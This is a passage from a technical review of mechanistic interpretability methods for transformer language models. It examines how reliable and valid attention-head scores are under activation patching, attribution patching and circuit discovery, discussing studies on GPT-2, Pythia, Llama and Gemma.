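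GPT-2 showed no such pattern. Much of the experience with direct logit attribution comes from GPT-2, so the method may look more reliable than it is in newer models. However, the study measured whole layers, and the part that gets cancelled may not affect the two logits a researcher is comparing. The corrections were also strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, whereas heads like the name movers are near the end.

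### A patch that works by another route

A high score can mislead because the patch produces the expected answer by a route the intact model doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when researchers patch only one direction within a component's activation. They measure how far the source and target activations extend along a direction v of length 1, and move the target by the difference:

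patched = target + (p_source − p_target) · v

The patch works only if the two prompts differ along v and moving along v can affect the output. A direction can meet both conditions by mixing two unrelated directions, one disconnected and one dormant. The prompts differ along the disconnected direction, but it has no effect on later computation. The dormant direction could affect the output, but the prompts don't differ along it.

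Their example is a network with three hidden units. An input x sets the units to (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3, which equals x. Unit 3 carries the signal, unit 1 is disconnected, and unit 2 is dormant. This is what happens with a patch from input 5 into input 1, along the direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
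| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output is exactly what a successful patch should give, but unit 3 hasn't changed. Unit 1 differs between the inputs, and that difference has moved unit 2 to a value that no real input produces.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, in the MLP block of layer 8. The block sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. The researchers trained a direction in its hidden units to make the model act as if "Mary" and "John" had swapped places, and compared it with one trained in the residual stream:

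| What they patched | Share of logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

One direction in the block seems to control nearly half of the logit difference, although patching the whole block slightly helps the right answer. Removing the disconnected part of this direction eliminates most of the effect, even though patching that part alone does nothing. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect after the same removal, as it should if the model uses it.

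Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see these effects as facts about how networks spread information over many units. Nothing keeps natural variation out of directions that later components ignore, so a genuine representation can have a disconnected part too. They apply the test to unit 3 of the example network, which carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of its direction lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the test seems to reject the right answer.

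This objection depends on the length of the vector. Removing the disconnected part leaves a vector of length about 0.45, which Wu and colleagues use for patching without rescaling. They note that Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Rescaling brings the output back to 5, so unit 3 passes, although Wu and colleagues say it makes the discrepancy worse. But the misleading mix of units 1 and 2 then passes too, because the network has a single output and only one direction can affect it. The example explains the geometry well but can't show whether the test works.

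Wu and colleagues also object to the metric because a model can lose half its logit difference with no change in behaviour, as when a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true, but GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, so a 46.7% loss is about 1.6 logits. Wu and colleagues regard a 4.2% flip rate as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually contribute to the same function, so one can matter even if patching it alone does not flip the answer.

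Much of the disagreement is about whether the boundaries between a model's components are meaningful. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the hidden units of their example would swap the genuine and misleading directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP block with the residual stream around it. Anyone who accepts the boundaries as meaningful has good reason to side with Makelov and colleagues here, since the block as a whole gives the model almost no information about which name comes first.

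The result is about patching subspaces and doesn't discredit scores from patching whole heads. Replacing all three units in the example gives (5, 0, 5), which leaves the dormant unit at zero, and patching the whole MLP block produced no false positive. MLP blocks can also have unusually many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP block's 3,072 hidden units write into a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 directions among those units have no effect. A head writes from 64 dimensions into the same 768, so that step need not lose any of them.

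Patching a whole head can still create unnatural combinations with other heads, as Grant and colleagues' work suggests. But the subspace result applies directly only when a researcher patches a direction within a head's output and concludes that the head represents something.

### Moving a computation to another prompt

A head may contribute to the answer by its normal route and still not do what its label says. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this third step in versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from five families: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. Quirke separates four kinds of evidence:

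1. *Necessity:* removing the head damages one family of prompts more than the others.
2. *Decodability:* a simple classifier can read the task from the head's output.
3. *Repair:* putting the head's own normal output back undoes the damage.
4. *Transfer:* moving its output into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model perform the original one.

The time problems in Qwen looked promising. Zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop in any other problem family was 0.486 nats, a factor of 1.6. The leading head was head 0.0, the first head of the first layer. Restoring its normal output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, compared with 6% when restoring it over the answer.

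Quirke then took the head's output from a prompt that asked for a time some hours later and patched it into one that asked for a time some hours earlier. The log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 1.209. It rose by 1.338 when both prompts asked for the same computation, so the first result does not show that the patch transferred addition. The log-probabilities of other candidate answers, including some in the wrong format, also rose. The patch seems to have carried over the prompt's general content, which is plausible for a first-layer head, whose only input is the tokens and their positions.

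Other heads repaired nearly all the damage in their own prompts and transferred almost nothing:

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired over the prompt | Change in the source answer, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |

None of the heads Quirke tested passed all four tests. The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, with 25 prompts per family and no complete set of confidence intervals. The difference between 1.209 and 1.338 may therefore be noise, but the argument holds as long as the rise was no greater than the control's.

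More seriously, the method may not have been able to detect a transferable computation. Quirke ran two positive controls. In the first, a known function vector raised Qwen's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open. It had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, as the prompts in the head tests did. In the second, Quirke trained a tiny transformer on addition and subtraction three times. One run formed a compact signal for the operation, and adding that signal switched the answer 94% of the time, against 33% for the best control. That signal was in the residual stream, not in a head's output. Neither control shows that the method would work on a head in a large model with a competing instruction, so Quirke doesn't claim that transferable computations are absent.

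A head can also fail the transfer test and still perform the operation attributed to it. A name mover head does its copying through its weights, and its output contains the copied name, such as "Mary". Moving that output to another prompt would carry over "Mary" but not an instruction to copy. The test suits claims that a head's output signals which computation the rest of the model should perform. For claims about what the head itself computes, a more relevant test is to delete everything except the proposed mechanism, as McDougall and colleagues did.

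Quirke's arithmetic results are a simpler example of how a label can go wrong. Removing Qwen's five selected arithmetic heads lowered the log-probability of right answers by 0.364 nats in arithmetic and at most 0.051 elsewhere, so the heads looked specialised for arithmetic. Quirke then counted wrong answers on a larger set of prompts. Removing the heads damaged 9.2% of the arithmetic answers and up to 10.0% of the answers in the controls, mostly on time problems.

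### Whether one head is the right unit

All these scores are based on the assumption that it makes sense to ask what a single head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that has three distinct behaviours. Earlier work had found that the head helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a broad sample of text, it also attended between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and between the pieces of long words. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's internal activations. An ablation on line-breaking prompts could accurately measure the head's effect on line breaking without revealing the other two behaviours.

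A narrow task can also make a head look more specialised than it is. Another head in the same model had been named "answer selection" for its role in multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples where it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. It seemed to help the model repeat whatever earlier content was relevant. *Beyond Components* goes further. It splits heads, including some used in the IOI task, into separate directions and reports independent computations within a single head.

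Conversely, one computation can be spread over several heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) studies transformers trained on artificial sequences for which the researchers know the required computation exactly. The sequences have several independent parts, which the models keep separate in the residual stream. The heads don't have to keep them separate, because the task fixes only the heads' combined contribution.

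Suppose a computation requires 0.6 units of information from an earlier position. One head can supply all of it, two heads can supply 0.3 each, or one can supply 0.9 while another subtracts 0.3. The model's output is the same in each case, but the heads' scores differ. The paper therefore combines attention and output across heads into one quantity, which recovers the expected pattern even when the individual attention maps look meaningless.

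There is some evidence of sharing between heads in real models. Wu and colleagues looked in layer 8 of GPT-2 small for the signal that marks which position the name movers should avoid. Patching a trained direction in the combined attention output gave the predicted answer about 48% of the time. Patching a single head never gave that answer, and patching heads 8.6 and 8.10 together, the two S-inhibition heads in that layer, gave it less than 20% of the time. Single heads may still carry part of the signal, because counting flipped answers misses partial effects. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into simpler parts and finds that most of the query and key parts have some weight in every head of the layer. The paper calls this weak evidence because a nonzero weight may have very little effect.

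Luger and colleagues say they know of no confirmed case in a real language model where a behaviour is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear from several together, though they expect such cases to exist. Heads may therefore be a reasonable unit of analysis for some behaviours and a poor one for others, and a head-level score doesn't show which case applies.

Changing the unit creates other problems. Patching directions within heads brings back the problem that Makelov and colleagues described. Testing groups of heads quickly takes a lot of compute, since even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and nearly half a million groups of three.

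## Whether the scores repeat

A head's score on a fixed prompt is the same every time, so error in a score means that it would change if the researcher changed something that shouldn't matter to the claim, such as using 50 other sentences about Mary and John. A score's reliability, meaning how closely it agrees with the score from a nearly identical measurement, depends on what the researcher wants to generalise over.

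| What changes | Example | Claim at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of prompts | new sentences from the same template | the head has this average effect on the task |
| Run of a circuit search | a second search keeps different connections | the head belongs to *the* circuit |
| Approximation | a gradient replaces the patched runs | the head has this effect or this rank |
| Trained copy | the same design, trained from new random weights | models of this kind have such a head |

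### From one prompt to many

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a patching score as a random variable because the prompt is drawn at random from all the prompts the researcher could have used. The researcher wants to know the average score over all of those prompts and estimates it from the few tested.

In one study, researchers computed exact patching effects for every connection between components in GPT-2 small, on indirect object identification (IOI) and date-range completion. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with a gradient-based shortcut, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They conclude that finding stable circuits from a limited sample is precarious.

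The conclusion is too strong for average scores, because averaging reduces the noise:

standard error of the average = standard deviation / √(number of prompts)

With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 20% if it is twice the mean. An error of 20% is small enough to separate strong connections from weak ones, but not to rank two similar ones. Adding prompts doesn't help with claims about a single sentence, where the true effect may be much larger or smaller than average.

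Méloux and colleagues also tested how much whole circuits change. They made 100 new datasets for each model and task by drawing prompts with replacement from the original set (a bootstrap), then searched for a circuit in each one. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between the connections in two such circuits:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
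| IOI | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Later year | not reported | 0.42 | 0.33 |

They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of the eight results reaches it. Some of the low values come from very small circuits that work badly. In a related comparison on the instruction-tuned Llama, the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 connections, and their outputs differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. Replacing just two of seven connections lowers the Jaccard similarity to 5/9, or 0.56.

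The average similarity was 0.79 with freshly generated datasets and 0.80 with reworded prompts, but only 0.56 with the bootstrap. This is odd because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate fresh samples, so it should give about the same answer. For Llama-3.2-1B on the IOI task, the circuits also disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap but only 15% with fresh datasets. The bootstrap and fresh-dataset tests probably differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts, so it is unsafe to infer, as Méloux and colleagues do, that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts' wording than to sampling noise.

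Changing the search settings had a large effect too. On the date task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two settings gave circuits with a similarity of 0.086, although their disagreement with the full model was almost the same (19% and 20%). One circuit had 28 connections and the other had 10, and they shared only three of the 35 distinct connections. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the similarity would have been 10/28, or 0.36.

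The strongest connections were much more stable. Méloux and colleagues varied the prompts and settings together for the date task in GPT-2 small and got 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of them, and just four appeared in more than 80%. One of those four, head 9.9's direct connection to the output, appeared in 84%. A researcher could therefore be fairly confident about that head while being unsure about most of the circuit.

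### Different circuits that do the same thing

Unstable circuits would be less worrying if the different versions behaved alike. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten distracting words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control. They ran the ACDC search three times for each condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

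| Model | Jaccard similarity, same band | Jaccard similarity, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Circuits found for different frequency bands differed only slightly more than circuits from repeated searches on the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band shared only about 56% of their connections. That is still far more than chance would produce, since each circuit keeps about 3% of the model's connections and two random sets of that size would have a similarity of about 0.014.

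Each search used new sentences, so the study can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the search. The search could magnify small differences between prompts because ACDC removes connections one at a time. If two connections do the same job, removing the first does little harm but makes the second essential, so a slight change in the prompts can decide which one remains.

To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band, so the added connections were hardly specialised. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small transformers to follow two different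 rules, and their procedure correctly found that these models' circuits differed in function, so its failure to find specialised circuits in Pythia is informative.

But the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while those found with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for more common words.

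Both studies compared sets of connections, not head scores. A set can change a lot even when the underlying scores barely change. Suppose a search keeps everything above 0.10, and two heads have average effects of 0.11 and 0.09, each with a standard error of 0.02. Both scores are fairly precise, but each head will often switch in and out of the circuit. A head's patching score can also stay the same while the search selects different connections to and from it.

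Bayat Makou and colleagues report reassuring results about particular heads. Between 85% and 100% of the standard copying mechanism, in which previous-token heads feed induction heads, belonged to the part common to all conditions. Connections found in only one band came disproportionately from heads that attend to the first token or spread their attention widely. Only 1% to 2% of these single-band connections appeared in all three searches, compared with 57% to 82% of the common ones.

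### Attribution patching as a straight-line estimate

Patching every head of Llama-3.1-8B takes 1,024 patched runs for each prompt. Attribution patching replaces them with one backward pass, the calculation that finds how quickly the output changes with each activation. If a head's activation is *a*, the patch changes it by *δ*, and *M* is the output metric, then:

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

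The estimate is the first term of a Taylor series. It takes the slope of *M* at the starting point and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the patched value. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. Take a single activation with M(a) = 0.1a + 0.2a², and patch it from 0 to 2. The true effect is 1.0. The slope at 0 is 0.1, so the estimate is 0.2, and the second-order term supplies the missing 0.8.

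If the slope at the starting point is zero, the estimate is zero no matter how large the true effect is. This always happens when a researcher measures KL divergence from the clean output and takes the gradient in the clean run, because the divergence is at its minimum there. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduces EAP-IG, which addresses this problem by averaging the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. Méloux and colleagues used this method for their bootstrap circuits.

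Zhang and Wang ranked heads by the average absolute size of their estimated effects and compared the result with full patching. They used Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs of heads that both methods put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders:

| Model and task | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the same order | Error for the five strongest heads |
|---|---|---|---|
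| Pythia-410M, IOI | 0.35 | 68% | 22% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.57 | 78% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 0.72 | 86% | 52% |

The last column gives the average error as a share of the range of true scores. Gemma has the best ranking in the table but the worst errors for its strongest heads, so a good ranking doesn't mean the sizes of the scores are right.

Attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 4.11 in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads, but the estimate was 0.174, which ranked the head 27th. The two rankings shared 14 of their top 15 heads, 19 of their top 20 and 25 of their top 26, and the head missing from the estimated ranking must have been 4.11 each time.

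Adding the second-order term raised the head's estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. For the five strongest heads in GPT-2 small, this correction reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and applying the correction in five smaller steps reduced the error to 3%. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction increased the error from 22% to 47% because the patch moved the activations too far for two terms of the series to be accurate. Using five steps reduced the error to 18%.

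Zhang and Wang also flag an estimate as suspect when the size of the second-order term, divided by the size of the estimate, is above 0.3. Head 4.11 had a ratio of 1.32. In Pythia-410M, this cut-off caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. It is therefore more useful for choosing what to recheck than for rejecting estimates.

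Pinier and colleagues made a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads. The Pearson correlation between the estimates and full patching was 0.983, but the Spearman correlation was only 0.60. The methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads, 90% of the top 50 and 91% of the top 150.

These figures are compatible, because a few strong heads dominate the Pearson correlation and thousands of heads with almost no effect dominate the Spearman correlation. Kendall's correlation is often about two-thirds of Spearman's, so 0.60 is also consistent with Zhang and Wang's results. Top-head overlap shows only whether both methods select the same heads, and even at 95% overlap, one method's top heads can omit a head as important as 4.11.

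| Claim based on attribution patching | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| This list contains most of the strongest heads | well, in the models tested |
| This weak head matters more than that one | poorly |
| This head restores 0.2 of the logit difference | poorly, without full patching |
| This head hardly matters | poorly, without full patching |

Researchers can fix much of this by running full patching on a shortlist of heads, if the list is longer than the circuit they expect to find. In GPT-2 small, patching the 30 heads with the highest estimated scores would have caught head 4.11.

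A reliability test would not reveal an error that recurs in every sample of prompts. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes one that arises with the recent OLMo models, which rescale the output of each attention layer before adding it to the residual stream. A calculation that divides this output among the heads but skips the rescaling gives contributions about three times too large, whatever the prompts. Reblitz-Richardson recommends checking that the heads' contributions sum to what the layer adds to the residual stream, with an upper limit as well as a lower one. The evidence comes from one research programme, but the check is simple enough to run on any model.

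### Another trained copy

A head's number within its layer is just a label. The outputs of the heads in a layer are added together, so exchanging the weights of heads 9.9 and 9.2 in GPT-2 small would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. If OpenAI had trained the model again from different random weights, we would have no reason to expect the new head 9.9 to be a name mover. Correlating the scores of same-numbered heads in two trained copies would therefore not measure reliability.

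Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes comparing roles instead. Heads in two models might correspond because they

- perform the same function
- develop at the same point in training
- sit at a similar depth
- connect to other components in the same way
- occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

The layer number, unlike the head number, can be part of such a comparison, since later layers read what earlier ones have written.

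Trott tested two of these, timing and depth, on previous-token heads. The models were Pythia versions with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random starting points. Trott scored each head by its average attention from each token to the one before it, measured on English stories at 16 points in training, and tracked the highest score of any head in each trained copy.

The timing was very consistent. Strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and one curve fitted to all the copies accounted for 95% of the variance in the highest score. The heads' depth varied more, especially between models of different sizes. When Trott instead scored heads by the ratio of attention on the previous token to attention on the current one, the results for depth changed but the results for timing did not.

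Previous-token attention also started earlier, rose faster and peaked higher in larger models. The higher peak may be partly statistical, because larger models have more heads, and the highest of 384 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 24. Trott also notes that the study measured only attention, so it can't establish that the heads perform the same function.

The evidence is stronger for induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues found them forming early in models of many sizes. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott writes that, as far as he knows, researchers have made all five comparisons for induction heads except the comparison of weights. Bento has since begun that one by showing that heads with high induction scores tend to have low values of ρ in four models.

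There is much less evidence of this kind for the heads in the IOI circuit. The detailed results on head 10.7 come from a single trained model, so they are good evidence about that head but don't show how often retraining GPT-2 small would produce a similar head.

### What to report with a score

A reader can't judge a head score without knowing the prompts. Researchers should report how many prompts they used, how they generated them, and which corrupted prompt or replacement value they chose. If the score comes from attribution patching, they should also report the exact effects for the heads they discuss.

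A report of a head's score should also give an interval. The simplest way to get one is to draw the prompts with replacement many times and recalculate the score each time. Recalculating the ranks too shows whether the head ranked third could just as well have been tenth. For a circuit, the report can list how often each head appeared across the resampled datasets, which is more informative than a single Jaccard figure.

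A report should distinguish the seeds used to choose prompts from the seeds used to train models. Rerunning an experiment with new prompt seeds tests whether a result is stable within one model. Testing whether the result holds across training runs requires models trained from different seeds, so a researcher with only one trained model should limit the claim to that model.

A random-head baseline shows how unusual the score is. It should use enough sets of random heads, drawn from the same layers as the scored heads. Pinier and colleagues compared each ranking with five random orderings. In a single model, a ranking no better than random would do more damage than all five about one time in six, although agreement across 17 models makes the overall result much stronger. Bayat Makou and colleagues used 100 random sets of connections for each circuit, so a random circuit would beat them all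 only about 1% of the time.

A result for an invented head might read: "On 64 IOI sentences, restoring head 5.3 by full patching recovered 0.25 of the lost logit difference (95% interval 0.15 to 0.35). The other heads in its layer recovered 0.01 on average and 0.06 at most. We tested one trained model."

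## Whether different scores agree and tell tasks apart

A score can be reliable and still reflect the method more than the head. To separate the effect of the method from that of the trait, Campbell and Fiske measured several traits by several methods and compared all the correlations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) comes close to running this test on language models, with six tasks as the traits and two scoring procedures as the methods.

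### Six tasks and two methods

The study used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects described in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions. Each task had 1,000 prompts, each paired with a corrupted version that had the same format but a different correct answer.

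Both methods are forms of attribution patching. They multiply δ, the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations, by a gradient of the right answer's log-probability. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages five gradients:

score = δ · (1/5) Σ ∇M(k), summed over k = 0, …, 4

where ∇M(k) is the gradient when the input is k/5 of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Averaging guards against a single gradient that happens to be near zero.

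Relevance patching (RelP) computes one gradient on the corrupted prompt, using modified rules. The method treats attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants, replaces each activation function with a fixed multiplier, and halves the gradient where an MLP block multiplies two signals. These changes are meant to keep the total credit for the answer the same from one layer to the next.

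Because RelP holds attention weights constant, a head's score excludes its effect on where later heads attend. Suppose a name mover puts 0.6 of its attention on "Mary" because an S-inhibition head steered it away from "John". RelP gives credit to whatever wrote "Mary" at that position, but no credit passes back through the name mover's query to the S-inhibition head. In the terms of the psychologists' Standards, the score leaves out part of the construct.

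For each prompt, Li and Subramani listed the 10% of components with the highest scores, counting heads and whole MLP blocks together. They defined a task's circuit as the components that appeared on the lists for at least half of the prompts. The circuit included a median of 88.6% of the components on a prompt's list under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP, so the same components recur from prompt to prompt.

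### Two methods, one task

On the same prompt, the two methods' scores had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.36. Li and Subramani compared the EAP-IG scores with the absolute size of the RelP scores, so if the EAP-IG scores kept their signs, the true agreement could be somewhat higher. The comparison of circuits doesn't depend on that correlation:

| Comparison | Average Jaccard similarity |
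|---|---|
| One task, EAP-IG and RelP | 0.23 |
| Two tasks, both EAP-IG | 0.56 |
| Two tasks, both RelP | about 0.38 |

Two random sets of 10% of the components would have a similarity of about 0.05, so the methods agree more than chance would predict. But they fail Campbell and Fiske's third requirement, that two measures of one trait agree better than one method's measures of two traits. The similarity between methods on the same task is 0.23, lower than the similarities between tasks within a method (0.56 and 0.38), so the method used to find a circuit predicts its contents better than the task does.

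The ratio D, which should be above zero, gives an idea of how large the failure is:

D = 1 − 0.56/0.23 = −1.4

With RelP's cross-task figure, D is about −0.7. These values of D are only illustrations, because D is defined for correlations and the inputs here are Jaccard similarities, which depend on the sizes of the sets. But the circuits' different sizes can't explain the low agreement. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit has 24 components and the RelP circuit has about 18, so the similarity could have been as high as 0.75.

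The result is worse than it first looks because EAP-IG and RelP use the same δ and differ only in the gradient. On Campbell and Fiske's scale, agreement between such similar methods is closer to reliability than to validity. *Construct Validity*, a page of the Mechanistic Validity website, calls for methods that share no major assumptions, such as patching and an analysis of the weights. It reports that circuits for subject–verb agreement found by edge attribution patching and by weight analysis have a similarity of about zero. It gives no component counts, so that result is hard to assess.

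### The influence of MLP blocks

Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, they make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 26 of these blocks and 208 heads, so its top 10% is 24 components. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, which gives a similarity of at least 22/26, or about 0.85, whatever the tasks are.

The average overlap between tasks, 0.56, combines values of around 0.8 in the Gemma models and below 0.5 in the other three. The failure is much less severe in the Llama models, where the two methods' circuits overlap by 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the task.

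Blocks may dominate a list that ranks them alongside heads because they are larger units. One MLP block combines the outputs of thousands of neurons, while a head writes from a much smaller space, so a block has more opportunity to change the answer.

Li and Subramani report no agreement figures for heads alone, but their counts allow a rough estimate for addition in Llama-3.2-3B. EAP-IG's addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks and about 29 of the model's 672 heads. The circuits for the other five tasks contain about 18 blocks and 40 heads on average, and share 26 components with the addition circuit. All 18 of their blocks must be among those 26, which leaves about eight shared heads:

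head-only similarity = 8 / (29 + 40 − 8) ≈ 0.13

The similarity for the whole circuits is 0.29. Chance alone would produce about two shared heads, so the heads overlap more than that, but much less than the blocks do. Addition may be an unusually distinctive task, and other pairs of tasks probably share more heads. Whether heads meet the third requirement depends on how well EAP-IG and RelP agree about heads alone, which these counts don't measure.

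Only three attention heads appear in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, along with 14 MLP blocks. Head 4.10 puts 76% of its attention on the beginning-of-text token. Head 15.18 puts 74% on the body of the prompt, and much of that goes to the tokens the task depends on (34% to the digits in addition and 47% to the names in IOI). A researcher who studied only addition might have called it a digit head. Head 9.21 divides its attention between the beginning-of-text token and the body, and favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. These descriptions come from attention patterns on 16 prompts per task, so they don't establish what the heads write to the residual stream.

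### Ablating the wrong circuit

Li and Subramani also tested specificity by intervention. They removed a task's circuit by setting its outputs to zero and measured how much accuracy on that task fell. They then subtracted the average fall on the same task when each of the other five tasks' circuits was removed instead, and called the result the specificity gap. If accuracy on addition falls 70 points without the addition circuit and 40 points on average without one of the others, the gap is 30 points.

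| Circuits | Gap with zero ablation | Gap with mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

For circuits of heads and blocks, removing the wrong task's circuit did almost as much harm as removing the right one. Circuits of single neurons were far more task-specific but unstable, covering only about 4% of a typical prompt's top neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, sparse features (directions that another network learns to extract from the residual stream) behaved much like neurons.

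The near-zero gap may partly be a floor effect. Removing 24 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks very likely leaves the model unable to do any task, and two circuits that both disable the model will have the same effect on accuracy. The RelP results fit this explanation. In the Gemma models, RelP's circuits contain fewer than half of the blocks, and the gaps are 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, the circuits usually contain more than half, and the gaps are between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Five models are too few to confirm this, but they suggest that a test with smaller circuits, or with the blocks left intact, would be more informative.

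The same problem affects the test of whether a circuit matters at all. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of the same number of heads and blocks from outside the circuit. When a circuit contains 24 of the 26 blocks, only two remain for the random set, so it can't match the circuit's size. Removing EAP-IG circuits reduced accuracy more than removing the random sets did, by an average of 56% of the intact accuracy, but this mismatch probably makes that estimate too high. For RelP circuits, the extra loss was only 11%.

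They also separated the components shared by two tasks from those exclusive to one. For most tasks, removing the shared components did the most damage, and removing a task's exclusive components harmed other tasks at least as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, whose exclusive components accounted for 95% of its accuracy and only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

These experiments give good reason to doubt that a circuit mixing heads and blocks is specific to one task. They are weak evidence that head scores fail to distinguish tasks, because none of them removed heads alone.

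### When overlap is real

Low discriminant validity is a fault only if the tasks use different components. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the tasks may share components, since training may produce general-purpose operations that a model applies to many tasks.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a clear case of heads being shared between tasks. They compared IOI with a task in which the model reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and must name the colour of one. The sentences have little in common, but both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

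The IOI and colour-task circuits found by path patching in GPT-2 medium share 25 heads. Four other heads belong only to the IOI circuit and three only to the colour circuit, so the Jaccard similarity is 25/32, or 0.78. Both circuits detect a repeated word and end with largely the same heads copying the answer, but their middle steps differ. In IOI, inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, while in the colour task, "content gatherer" heads pass on which object the question is about.

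A patching method that favoured certain heads on every task could also produce an overlap of 0.78. Merullo and colleagues have better evidence than the overlap. GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of suppressing the wrong ones. When the researchers adjusted four heads to act as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit. A patching bias towards certain heads would not explain why an adjustment based on IOI improved accuracy on the colour task.

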